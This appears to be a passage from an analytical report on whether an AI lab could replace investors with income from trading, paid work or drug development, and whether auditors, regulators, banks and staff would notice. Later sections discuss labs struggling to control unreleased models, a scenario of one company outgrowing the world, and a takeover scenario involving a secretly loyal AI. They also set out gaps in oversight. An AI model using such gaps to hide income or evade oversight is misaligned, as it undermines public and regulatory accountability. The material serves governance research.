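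Testing a model on past prices is cheaper, but the model may remember from its training data what happened next. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) avoided this problem in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* by using headlines from after the model's training data ended. They asked ChatGPT whether each headline was good or bad news for the company, then simulated buying the stocks with good news and betting against those with bad news. The answers predicted the next day's returns, especially for smaller companies. The simulated profits shrank over the following years, as more investors began using language models.

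The result for smaller companies is of limited use to a lab because trading their stocks would earn little. A stock with $10 million of daily trading and volatility of 4% would yield one four-hundredth of the profit in the earlier example. An edge of 0.2% in that stock would earn about $7 a day, and an edge of 1% would earn about $900.

Live tests avoid the memory problem. In *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025), 21 models traded for 50 days at current prices in US stocks and in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Models that ranked high in general chatbot comparisons did not reliably make more money.

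Capital Gains suggests a reason general ability might not carry over to trading. Most of the text language models learn from comes from people trying to explain things to each other. Traders try to hide what they are doing, and once one of them starts exploiting a pattern, it becomes harder for others to find in the data. A model trained on past prices is therefore learning mostly from the patterns left after other traders had taken their profits.

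Trading firms seem to think a general model isn't enough for trading. Blockworks reports that Jane Street and Hudson River train their own. Jane Street also recently bought $6 billion of compute from the cloud company CoreWeave, and a machine-learning researcher at Jane Street says the firm measures its largest datasets in petabytes (millions of gigabytes). An AI lab would have more compute than any of these firms and probably better researchers, but it would have to obtain similar data and compete against companies that also use AI.

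### Why Medallion stays small

The Medallion fund, run by Jim Simons's firm Renaissance Technologies, has the best long-run record of any well-known fund. *The Man Who Solved the Market* (Zuckerman, 2019) puts its average annual return from 1988, when it began trading, to 2018 at 66% before fees and 39% after. Its trading profits over that period were more than $100 billion.

If Medallion had been able to reinvest all its profits at 66% a year, $1 billion would have grown to about $4 quadrillion in thirty years, several times the world's total wealth. Instead, Renaissance pays out profits to keep the fund at around $10 billion. It stopped accepting new outside investors in 1993 and paid out the last of them in 2005, leaving a fund for its own staff. At 66% a year, a $10 billion fund makes $6.6 billion, enough to pay Anthropic's compute bill for about five weeks.

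Renaissance also runs larger funds for outside investors, and these funds hold their positions for longer. In 2020 Medallion gained 76% before fees, while the funds for outsiders lost roughly a fifth or more. So even the researchers behind Medallion have not achieved similar results with much larger sums.

Other successful managers limit their size. Citadel, a hedge fund company separate from Citadel Securities, managed about $78 billion at the start of November 2026. It plans to return about half of its investors' profits for the year, roughly $3.5 billion, according to *Citadel Plans to Return About $3.5 Billion in 2026 Profits to Investors* (2026). It returned about $33 billion between 2017 and 2025. Managers usually earn more by managing more money, so Citadel's decision to return some is fairly good evidence that it expects the extra money to earn less.

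Medallion's record also shows how a trader can earn far more than the formula allows. Robert Mercer, who later helped run Renaissance, said the firm was right on 50.75% of its trades. By itself, that accuracy would give the firm an edge of 0.03%, and it would earn only about $1.3 million a year from the 500 stocks. Medallion made thousands of times as much by trading many times a day, in many markets, with borrowed money.

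AI might therefore help most by finding more small edges, since a lab could have thousands of agents look for them. But other firms are looking too, and nobody knows how many edges are left.

### How High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek

The clearest case of trading income paying for advanced AI is DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023 with backing from High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund he had co-founded. High-Flyer used AI to pick stocks and built its own computing clusters to do so. The first cost about 200 million yuan. The second, from 2021, cost about 1 billion yuan (roughly $150 million) and had around 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

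DeepSeek said that the chip time for the final training run of V3, the model it released in December 2024, cost $5.6 million. This figure excludes staff, earlier experiments and the price of the chips. SemiAnalysis, an outside research firm, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek's total spending on servers was about $1.6 billion. In a 2024 interview, Liang said that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money in the short term, and that its problem had never been money but the US ban on exporting advanced chips to China.

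For at least DeepSeek's first two years, its founder funded competitive models with money from a trading business and didn't have to persuade venture capitalists. This roughly matches the scenario in the reply to the investor argument.

But even $1.6 billion, spread over several years, would cover only about eight days of Anthropic's compute bill. High-Flyer also traded largely with its clients' money, which they can withdraw. A fund manager with $10 billion who charges 1% a year plus a fifth of the profits earns $500 million when the fund gains 20%. To earn $70.7 billion on those terms, High-Flyer would need to make 20% on $1.4 trillion of clients' money.

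### Could a lab earn $1 billion within a year?

The former trader who gave the $50 billion and $200 billion figures thinks a lab could set up a profitable trading firm in under a year and make $1 billion or more after expenses. Labs already employ many people from trading firms, perhaps more than any single trading firm does. Their models are also good at reading company reports and news releases, a skill some trading strategies depend on.

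The formula doesn't rule this out. A profit of $1 billion on the 500 stocks would require an edge of about 0.28%, which corresponds to being right 57% of the time. Several firms already make far more than $1 billion.

The weak part of the claim is its speed. A lab that made a serious effort could probably reach $1 billion in a few years, but doing so in the first year seems unlikely. Jane Street, Citadel Securities and Hudson River have each been building their businesses for more than twenty years, and the public tests of AI models don't suggest that a newcomer could catch up in one. The former trader also gives the example of AI trading in tiny markets that nobody bothers with today. Even if the AI took part in every trade, a hundred markets with $10,000 of trading a day each would earn $2.5 million a year at a profit of 1%. Reaching $1 billion would take 40,000 such markets.

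Capital Gains objects that anyone with this kind of skill could earn more elsewhere. A model that could predict how a rival fund manager will react could also predict what would persuade that manager to buy a car, and the largest fortunes have come from software companies, especially those that sell advertising. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, once had a small project inside Google to apply AI to investing, according to a biography the newsletter cites, but Google's parent company still makes most of its money from advertising.

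This is a good reason for an ambitious founder not to start a trading firm, but a weaker one for a lab leader who wants to avoid investors. Most of those fortunes consist of shares, which are valuable because investors expect future profits. The lab leader needs cash now, and trading firms produce a lot of it. Jane Street made a profit of $10.3 billion in the same quarter that OpenAI lost $6.95 billion, according to Blockworks.

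Trading also needs relatively little compute. Jane Street's $6 billion purchase from CoreWeave is small compared with the more than $40 billion it made in the first seven and a half months of 2026. A lab could probably give a trading team all the chips it could use without turning away many customers. The lab would gain most from any edge that no other firm had.

The objection becomes stronger as the sums grow. Once a lab is trading the best amount in each market, more chips raise its profit only if they improve its predictions or help it find new edges, whereas a lab with waiting customers can earn more by using the chips to serve them. A lab that matched Medallion could pay about 9% of Anthropic's bill from trading. If it matched Jane Street's 2025 revenue and 64% margin, it would make $25 billion, or 36% of the bill.

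### Bad months and lenders

Compute bills are due every month, but a trading firm can lose money in some months. Jane Street lost $15 billion in July, its first losing month in about a decade. That amount would have paid Anthropic's compute bill for two and a half months. Part of the loss came from bets on Asian shares and part from the firm's investment in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that specializes in AI companies.

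That fund itself did worse in July, when its AI investments fell and its lenders made margin calls, demanding more cash or collateral. To meet them, it sold a large part of its shares to Citadel. Its founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, used to work at OpenAI, but knowing the AI industry well was not enough to prevent these losses.

Strategies that seem unrelated can also fail together. In August 2007, many quantitative funds had borrowed money to hold similar positions. When some began to sell, prices moved against the others, forcing them to sell too. Capital Gains calls this a signal "you get to test exactly once". Several labs trading with similar models could end up in the same situation.

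Jane Street has never taken money from outside shareholders, Sen reports, so a trading firm can become very large without them. But it does borrow. In August it was preparing to issue $14.6 billion of bonds, partly to replace older loans, and had to explain the July loss to prospective lenders, according to Doherty and colleagues. A lab that traded only with its own cash would not have to explain its losses to lenders, but it would need enough in reserve to absorb a loss like July's and still pay its landlords.

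## Judging whether a lab would gain by keeping its best models for itself

Paid work and trading both earn more when nobody else has an equally good model, so a lab that sells its best model helps its competitors. The former trader who expects labs to profit by running their own businesses thinks this is why they will eventually keep their best models for themselves. Labs have limited room to raise prices instead, because customers can easily switch between them. The trader guesses that customers would pay perhaps 20% more for a slightly better model.

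### An advantage is worth less when two firms have it

The trader gives the example of a price gap in bitcoin. Suppose bitcoin costs 1% more on one exchange than on another, and $100 million a year can be traded across the gap. If only one trader knows about it, that trader makes $1 million a year. If a second trader finds out, their competition might shrink the gap to 0.5%, so together they make only $500,000 a year.

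Suppose a trading secret earns one trader $1 million a year, but would earn two traders only $250,000 each if they shared it. The second trader would pay at most $250,000 a year for the secret, while sharing it would cost the first trader $750,000, so no price suits them both. A lab that rents its model to trading firms has the same problem. Each firm would pay no more than the model earns it, and the model earns each firm less as more firms use it.

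This reasoning applies only when users compete for the same money. A hospital that uses a model to summarize patient records loses nothing when another hospital does the same, so a lab can charge both the full price. Many uses fall in between. A software company saves money by having AI write its code, but has to pass some of the savings on to customers once its rivals also use AI. The trader accepts that not every business resembles the bitcoin example. The forecast is that labs will keep their best models for a few very profitable uses and sell second-best ones to everyone else.

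Big Technology argues that the choice depends on how far ahead a lab is. A lab with a long lead should sell its models at a high markup, and labs that are roughly tied should sell products built on their models. Withholding its best model makes most sense for a lab with a narrow lead, which can use the model to build products that competitors can't yet match. This seems to conflict with the trader example, since a secret is worth most to someone who will be the only one to have it for a long time. But a lab with a long lead could sell its model to the hospitals while withholding it from other traders.

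### Why shopping centers rent to shops

A commenter asked the trader why shopping center owners rent units to shops instead of running the shops themselves. The trader answered that most shops have low margins or small markets, and that an owner's real advantage is the building.

Suppose the owner of a retail unit would make $200,000 a year by running a café there, and a coffee chain would make $300,000 before rent. Any rent between those two figures leaves both better off. By the same logic, even a lab with the best model should go into an industry only if it would make more there than specialists, who may make better use of the model, would pay for it.

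Shopping centers can also promise a café that it will be the only one in the building, and the café will pay more for that. Similarly, a lab could rent its best model to a single trading firm or drug company, so that experts would use it and no competitor would share the advantage. The trader's essay mentions partnerships of this kind. They would be a better fit for a lab that wants profit than for a leader who wants independence.

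### How long a lead lasts

The same commenter asked what a lab would gain if open models, which anyone can download and run, were only 12 months behind. The trader thought the gap was closer to six months. In June 2026, Anthropic said that many other companies might have models in the same class as its Mythos model within 6 to 12 months, according to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026).

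Suppose Larch, the invented lab with sales of $1 billion a month, stops selling its newest model and loses 40% of its sales. It spends six months building a business around the model, which then brings in $600 million a month. Leaving out the cost of building the business, Larch is $2.4 billion worse off after six months and gains a net $200 million a month after that. It breaks even 18 months after it stopped selling the model.

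If rivals catch up after a year and the business loses its advantage, Larch is still $1.2 billion behind. It also has to fund the first six months. Its surplus in a steady year is $2 billion, or $1 billion per half year, so it would need another $1.4 billion from savings or investors.

Larch could keep its business six months ahead of everyone else's by replacing its model whenever it trains a better one. OpenAI had a similar lead when it used its Astra model internally before releasing it. In a post quoted in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the company's coding product Codex, called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" from that period and said it had let the team bring some plans forward by six months. But OpenAI used the time to improve products that it sells. To stay ahead indefinitely, a lab also has to keep paying for frontier compute,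 which its own business was supposed to fund.

Competition makes selling less attractive too. *A Change in AI Strategy* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of one model, Luna, by more than 80%, and that frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53% in August to the mid-40s. Tunguz is a venture capitalist and so not a neutral source, but *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026) also describes pressure on prices, arguing that open models can hold down everyone's prices without winning much of the market. Meta, for example, now gives away a model that runs on two desktop computers. A lab with a narrow lead therefore earns less from selling its model, but it also has little time to profit from keeping the model to itself.

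### What a lab would lose in sales

Anthropic has already signed contracts for most of its compute, so each dollar of lost sales leaves it with almost a dollar less to pay that bill. The table shows what share of its sales Anthropic could replace by running various businesses of its own. It uses the third-quarter sales rate of $67.8 billion a year and the earlier estimates for trading and paid work.

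| Business | Cash a year ($ billions) | Share of Anthropic's sales it would replace |
|---|---|---|
| Trading at Medallion's scale | 6.6 | 10% |
| Paid work, middle estimate | 18 | 27% |
| Trading at Jane Street's 2025 scale | 25 | 37% |
| Paid work, high estimate | 144 | 212% |

If Anthropic matched Jane Street and also reached the middle estimate for paid work, it could lose about 63% of its sales and still have as much money as before. It would need two very successful new businesses just to offset that loss.

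No lab has tried this, so the loss is hard to predict. Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter hints at what happens when customers find a lab's products less impressive. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's, though customers were also concerned about how Fable's data was stored, and demand may dip in summer. Anthropic was still selling very strong models at the time, so a lab that offered only last year's models would presumably do much worse.

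Tunguz's figures suggest that more than half of tokens already come from models below the frontier, so many customers might be content with a lab's second-best model. But they could also get a similar open model for less.

A lab could withhold its best model from competitors and still keep more of its sales and customers by selling products that run on the model. Anthropic had introduced 13 tools for particular kinds of work, including law and finance, by mid-2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders*. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* reports that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, now brings in more revenue than Cursor, a coding company that is also an Anthropic customer.

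Customers don't wait for this to happen. Figma, which makes design software, pulled out of a partnership after Anthropic expanded its own design tool into a direct competitor. Cursor and the legal AI company Harvey have begun training their own models, according to 龙 in *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, a Chinese article on whether labs will stop selling their best technology to businesses. Income from a lab's own products also comes from customers, so the lab still depends on outsiders.

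### Models that labs already hold back

In November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to control them in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

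Their reason was safety, and withholding models for safety alone would affect a lab's finances very differently from the trader's plan. If a lab can't control a model, giving it a trading account or a company to run would be reckless. The lab would therefore lose sales without gaining a business, and would need investors more than before. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

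One way to tell whether a lab withheld a model for safety or for profit is to watch what it does with the model later. A lab worried about safety should release the model once it has working safeguards, while a lab that profits from having it alone should look for reasons to wait. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, and said it would not release the model publicly until it had safeguards. Anthropic later sold a version of Mythos as Fable 5. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Astra was generally available by early September.

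Both labs went back to selling within months. Anthropic then tried to loosen some of the safeguards because customers complained that its models refused too many requests (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Commercial pressure seems to have favored selling more, at least until September.

Fable 5 is a less clear case. Anthropic reduced the model's performance when customers used it to build their own AI software or hardware, and at first didn't tell them. Anthropic said it aimed to stop rival labs and foreign adversaries from using the model to improve their own technology. The Decoder reports that developers suspected Anthropic wanted to protect its own products.

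Safety and commercial advantage could both explain why a lab restricts a model. A rival can train a new model on the answers of an existing one, a method called distillation, and the copy may lack the original's safeguards. Preventing distillation is good for safety and protects the lab's lead. Anthropic also weakened Fable on hacking tasks, but 龙 notes that labs don't have to weaken the models behind their own applications. So a restriction adopted purely for safety can still give a lab's products an advantage.

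A lab may have ordinary reasons for not releasing a model. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 appears to be more powerful than Mythos, and staff use it heavily for coding and generating data. The company described it as one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to sell, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 may help Anthropic make better products, but nothing suggests that it runs a business.

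### Drugs as a business of their own

The trader says labs might also use their own models in drug development, and cites Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio, a small biotech company, as evidence. Anthropic paid about $400 million in shares, according to Fierce Biotech's *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal*. Muppidi and Palazzolo report in *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million* that Coefficient's staff were to join a group that develops tools for the biotech industry. Taken alone, the purchase therefore fits a plan to sell AI to drug companies at least as well as a plan to compete with them. Because Anthropic paid in shares, Coefficient's owners became investors in Anthropic.

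Anthropic's later moves fit the trader's forecast better. In September, Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported that the company was setting up its own laboratory. In October, Anthropic announced its own drug programs in *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), including some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy.

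Some of these came from Mithril Medicine, a company Anthropic had bought, which had one full-time employee. Its founder, Cody Tranbarger, used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories and took a treatment from an idea to promising results in mice in under 18 months (刘 (2026), in *一家“一人药企”被Anthropic收购，AI巨头为何纷纷杀入制药业？*). This partly answers the objection that AI labs lack the skills and equipment for such work, because Tranbarger could hire outside laboratories that had them.

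Most of the time and money comes afterward, however. Anthropic expects the first human trial of a Mithril treatment in late 2028 at the earliest. The head of the drug company Novartis says it takes about 12 years to get a drug from development to approval, and thinks AI could cut this to seven or eight (The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases*). AI can speed up information handling and project management, but it can do little to shorten animal and human trials. The success rate might rise, but only from 8% to 16%.

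A Deloitte study of 20 large drug companies, cited by 刘, put the average cost of developing a drug at $2.67 billion in 2025. The companies' expected return was 7% a year, or 2.9% without a group of popular weight-loss and diabetes drugs. At 7% a year, a lab would need about $1 trillion invested in drugs to cover Anthropic's $70.7 billion compute bill. AI might raise the return a great deal, but even at 20% the lab would need about $350 billion. A lab that borrowed at 9%, the usual rate on Broadcom's notes, would lose money on the average drug program.

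Selling early discoveries to a drug company would need less capital, but most of the payment comes later. According to *AI大厂进军医药，但资本市场等不了十年* (袁, 2026), an article on AI companies' plans in medicine, AstraZeneca's deal with the Chinese company CSPC could be worth $5.33 billion, but only $110 million (about 2%) was due up front. The rest depends on trials, approval and sales.

Other AI companies have raised outside money for drug development. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind, raised $2.1 billion even though it is part of Alphabet. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly spun off its drug business, which then raised about $290 million. In the short run, then, drug development increases AI companies' use of outside investment.

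Anthropic may not intend its own drug programs to pay for compute. When it announced them, it said it would work on diseases that the industry considers unprofitable, and that the experience would help it build better tools for customers. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* describes medicine as part of the company's plan to show shareholders a profit. Working on unprofitable diseases is compatible with that plan if the programs mainly help Anthropic sell Claude to drug companies.

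One commenter expected labs to start with software businesses instead, since their executives already understand software and could easily hire experienced people. Such businesses also need few physical assets and can bring in money within months, but rivals with similar models could copy them just as quickly.

### Could one company outgrow the world?

All of these estimates assume that rivals stay fairly close behind. Tom Davidson considers a much longer lead in an appendix to Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the world economy. In his scenario, a company ends up producing more than half of the world's output.

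A lab first has to gain a monopoly on frontier AI. It might be the first to automate AI research, improve its software very quickly, and use the resulting lead to buy most of the world's AI chips. It might pay for them with outside investment, or its better software might let it earn more from each chip than anyone else could. It could also protect its lead by lobbying for favorable rules or even sabotaging rivals. The lab would then control nearly all of the world's cognitive labor, adjusted for quality.

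But thinking alone doesn't produce cars or chips. The company would also need more physical capital, such as factories, machines and robots, than everyone else combined. Davidson puts the world's stock at about $400 trillion, so the company would never catch up even if it spent $1 trillion a year. It would have to build factories and robots that make more factories and robots.

Suppose the lab starts with $1 trillion of such capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. If the capital doubles every month, it will reach $512 trillion by then. The table shows the results for slower growth, assuming the rest of the world doesn't grow.

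| Time to double | Capital after nine months ($ trillions) | Time to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 512 | about 9 months |
| 3 months | 8 | just over 2 years |
| 1 year | 1.7 | almost 9 years |

Davidson originally thought a company was unlikely to manage this because physical capital would take about a year to double after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially any thinking a person can. After nine months, the company would still have less than half a percent as much physical capital as the rest of the world.

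In a note added later, Davidson now thinks the relevant moment comes after a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves its own software and goes well beyond AGI. Such AI might design factories that reproduce much faster, so Davidson now considers it more plausible that a company could outgrow the world. The scenario still depends on a monopoly, a large stock of starting capital and a government that doesn't interfere.

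### Money and permission come first

A much smaller lead might be enough to replace investors. But Davidson's scenario has the same problem as Larch's business and Anthropic's drug programs, because the lab has to invest money before its lead produces income.

The first $1 trillion is a serious obstacle. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was $2.5 billion, and at that rate saving $1 trillion would take a century. Even at the high estimate for income from paid work, $144 billion a year, it would take about seven years if the lab spent none of that income on compute. To start sooner, the lab would need investors, and the trader doubts that it could raise $1 trillion from them. Investors could therefore refuse to fund the project that would make the lab independent of them, though the potential profits might well persuade them to invest.

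Government is the other obstacle. Davidson expects a company in this position to lobby hard, fight antitrust cases in court and try to make officials depend on its services. The government would still have strong national security reasons to step in, because factories on that scale could also make weapons. A lab might face government action much earlier. 龙 expects Anthropic to face a large antitrust investigation if it withholds its best models to hold back competitors.

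Government policy could also lengthen a lab's lead. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open models, and tighter scrutiny of those models would benefit companies that keep theirs closed (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)). The labs may be right about the risks, but rules that slowed open models would also give the labs more time to profit from any models they kept to themselves.

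But official support can disappear quickly. Early in 2026, the Pentagon cut its use of Claude and labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over safety limits. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). The Pentagon could punish one lab because another was ready to replace it. A lab with a monopoly would be harder to replace, but the government would have much more reason to take control of it.

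## Checking what outsiders would notice

A lab that could live on its own income would still face the fourth test, which is whether it could keep outsiders from working out what is going on. They might notice that money is coming in, that AI is earning it, or what the money is for.

Reporting rules deal mostly with money. Legislators wrote them for businesses run by people, so a company rarely has to say whether a person or a model did the work. It has to explain its plans even less often. One exception is a share sale, because a prospectus must say how the company will use the proceeds, if only in general terms. A company that earns the same amount by trading doesn't have to say this. If a lab replaced investors with income, its leaders would therefore avoid one of the few requirements to say publicly what they want money for.

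### Company accounts and audits

Anthropic joined the Nasdaq stock exchange in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It now has to file accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter, and audited accounts every year. Its quarterly accounts are due 45 days after the quarter ends, and its first annual report 90 days after the year ends. Money that Anthropic earned on January 1 would be in its published totals by mid-May.

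That delay may grow, because the SEC has proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. Money earned on January 1 might then not appear in the accounts until mid-August. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) argues that the proposal understates the harm this would do. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that investor groups including the CFA Institute have warned that the change would widen information gaps.

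Outsiders can learn more about the new income from the company's accounts if it is large compared with the rest of the business. A company generally has to report a line of business separately if its managers run it as a distinct unit and it accounts for at least 10% of revenue, profit or assets. At the third-quarter rate, a tenth of Anthropic's revenue is $6.8 billion a year, but a tenth of its adjusted operating profit is only about $1 billion. Trading income is mostly profit, so a trading business would probably reach the 10% threshold much earlier than a business that does paid work.

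For smaller sums, the company and its auditor have to judge whether a reasonable investor would care. Auditors often start from about 5% of profit or 0.5–1% of revenue, and for Anthropic either method gives a threshold of roughly $500 million a year. SEC staff warn against relying on percentages alone, since even a small sum can matter if it conceals something unlawful. An auditor who found $100 million of unexplained income should therefore still ask about it, though the answer might never be made public.

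Anthropic's first annual report, due by the end of March 2027, will include the matters its auditor found hardest to check, which the prospectus lacked. Cape Fear Advisors points out that auditors don't have to name these matters until a newly listed company files its first annual report. The auditor's opinion on Anthropic's internal controls should follow a year later.

Some of the most useful evidence is in the exhibits attached to a prospectus. Rijo reports that Anthropic filed 33 of them, including a list of subsidiaries and a letter from its former auditor. Such letters are usually routine, but they let an auditor say whether it agrees with the company's explanation for changing auditors, so one that left over unexplained income could object publicly. Anthropic redacted some details, such as chip prices, as the rules allow for terms that are confidential and not material, but readers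 can still see that the contracts exist.

An auditor can also check Anthropic's customer income against customers' own records, because most of its large customers are companies that record the same payments as costs. Sacra counts more than 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Together they provided 74% of revenue. If Anthropic reported income that no customer had paid, this would be hard to explain to an auditor who wrote to a sample of its listed customers.

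OpenAI isn't listed and doesn't have to publish accounts. Its audited results for 2025 became public about six months after the year ended, when the writer Ed Zitron obtained them and the *Financial Times* verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors, they showed that about half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft. That is more detail than many listed companies give about a supplier, but it became public only because someone leaked it.

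### Tax returns

A US corporation reports a whole year's income on one tax return. If its tax year ends in December, the return is due in mid-April, or in mid-October with an extension. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) might therefore not see a return covering income from January 2027 until October 2028.

Profitable companies also pay tax in four installments during the year. At the 21% federal rate, a company owes $21 million on a taxable profit of $100 million, $1.05 billion on $5 billion, and $10.5 billion on $50 billion. The last amount is about 2% of annual federal corporate income tax revenue. The IRS would notice it quickly, although an installment payment doesn't include an explanation of where the profit came from.

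A lab trying to fund itself might owe much less than this. Rent for compute is a business expense, so a lab that earned $5 billion from trading and spent it all on rent would have little profit left to tax. Its tax return would still show the income, with trading gains separate from sales, and a large company also has to reconcile its taxable profit with the profit in its accounts. The IRS must by law keep returns confidential, so the public sees only the summary of taxes in a listed company's accounts.

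### Trading records

The authorities would notice a trading business much sooner. Anyone who trades at least $20 million or 2 million shares of US-listed stocks and options in a day, or $200 million or 20 million shares in a month, has to register with the SEC, according to the agency's *Large Trader Reporting* (2011). The rule also covers foreign traders and requires them to file "promptly", according to *SEC Adopts Large Trader Reporting Regime*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. The SEC normally expects the form within about ten days.

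The trader receives an identification number and gives it to its brokers, who keep records of its trades and provide them to the SEC on request. Certain brokers must also watch for customers whose trading suggests they should have registered. The forms are confidential, according to *Large Trader Reporting Requirement*, a help page from the broker Firstrade.

The threshold is very low compared with the sums in this report. Under the earlier formula for market impact, a trader making $100 million a year from 500 large US stocks would trade about $920 million a day. That is 46 times the daily threshold, so the trader would cross it within ten minutes of starting.

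Quarterly holdings reports are public, but they take longer because each is due 45 days after the quarter ends. An institution that manages at least $100 million of US-listed shares has to list them on Form 13F, and the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026) confirms that this includes corporations investing their own money.

New filers have longer to report. If a lab first reached $100 million at the end of January 2027, its first report would cover the quarter ending in December and would be due on February 14, 2028. The form gives the number and value of the shares held on one day, but not what the lab bought and sold between reporting dates or how much it earned.

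A lab that managed other people's money, as High-Flyer does, might also have to file confidential reports on its funds. In April 2026, regulators proposed raising the threshold for those reports from $150 million to $1 billion under management, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Narrowing Hedge Fund Reporting Requirements* (2026).

The most complete record is the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders for US-listed stocks and options. Brokers and exchanges report each day's orders by the following morning, and only regulators can search the database. Each customer has an anonymous number that stays the same across brokers and exchanges, so a regulator can follow one trader's activity through the whole market.

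The database no longer links those numbers to names. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) removed the names and addresses of all customers, including companies, and required the database's operator to delete those it already held. A regulator who wants to identify a customer from a number now has to ask the broker.

SEC commissioner Caroline Crenshaw objected when the agency began removing names from the Consolidated Audit Trail in 2025. "We are wiping away the fingerprints from the scene of the crime," she said, according to CFO Brew's *SEC eliminates collection of names, addresses from Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The change probably matters less for a trading business as large as a lab would need, because the SEC would already have its name on a large-trader form.

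The SEC has proposed running the database itself. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that brokers and exchanges would send it substantially the same data, but Congress would pay instead of the industry. The SEC's ability to monitor trading would then depend partly on its budget. Comments on the proposal are due by January 25, 2027, and there is no date for a final rule, according to *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (Legis1, 2026).

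These records can identify a successful trader within days, but they wouldn't show that the trader was an AI. Computers already place most orders, and a language model's purchase of 1,000 shares looks the same as any other.

### Banks and work platforms

US banks must check who their customers are, understand what they do and watch for payments that don't fit. If a bank suspects a crime, or can find no reasonable explanation for unusual transactions of $5,000 or more, it must report them to the Treasury's financial crimes office, usually within 30 days of spotting them. It isn't allowed to tell the customer about the report.

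A large payment isn't suspicious if the customer is a large company. Anthropic takes in about $186 million a day at its third-quarter rate, so an extra $100 million over a year is about half a day's receipts. An extra $5 billion is nearly four weeks' receipts, and the bank might well ask about it, particularly if it came from a brokerage account instead of software customers. But the lab could truthfully answer that it trades shares, which is legal, and the bank would have no reason to file a report.

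Freelance sites see more of the work. Upwork checks identity documents and can ask for a live check of the person behind an account. US platforms also report a seller's earnings to the IRS if they exceed $20,000 and come from more than 200 transactions in a year. At $20 an hour, $100 million is a year's work for 2,500 people and about 2.5% of what clients spend on Upwork each year. If a few accounts did that much work, the site would have good reason to suspect automation.

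Clients spend less than $5 billion a year on Upwork in total, so a lab earning that much would need contracts with large companies. Those companies usually check a supplier's ownership, finances and insurance before they sign. They would also want to know who was doing the work, partly because someone has to answer for mistakes.

Revenue per employee would be another clue. Accenture takes in about $90,000 per employee. A consulting business with $5 billion in sales and 500 staff would take in $10 million, and anyone comparing the two would guess that machines were doing most of the work. A trading firm with the same sales and staff would look normal, because Jane Street made about $11 million per employee in 2025. Outsiders are therefore more likely to recognize AI-generated income if it comes from paid work than from trading.

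### Staff who report wrongdoing

Employees are the outsiders' best source on what the money is for. Several laws protect them, but each covers only certain kinds of report:

- The Sarbanes–Oxley Act protects staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, even if they tell only a manager. It has covered Anthropic's employees since the company went public, if not before.
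- The Dodd–Frank Act protects people who report violations of securities law to the SEC. If the case leads to penalties of more than $1 million, they can receive 10–30% of the money collected.
- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage serious safety risks at frontier labs and report a catastrophic danger. The largest labs must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

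An employee who learned that a lab was secretly building up a fortune from trading might not fit any of these categories. A company can legally earn money and be vague about what the money is for. The employee would need reason to believe that the company was misleading its shareholders, breaking another law or creating a catastrophic risk. A tax whistleblower can also earn a reward, but only if the company has underpaid its taxes.

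Staff still talk, as they did in November about Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models. Such leaks become less likely as AI does more of the work, because fewer people need to know. In Kastner's takeover scenario, the chief executive relies on a secretly loyal AI partly for this reason. Any of the employees at a 3,500-person trading business might talk, but a business run mostly by AI might have only a few dozen people who could.

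### What spending can reveal

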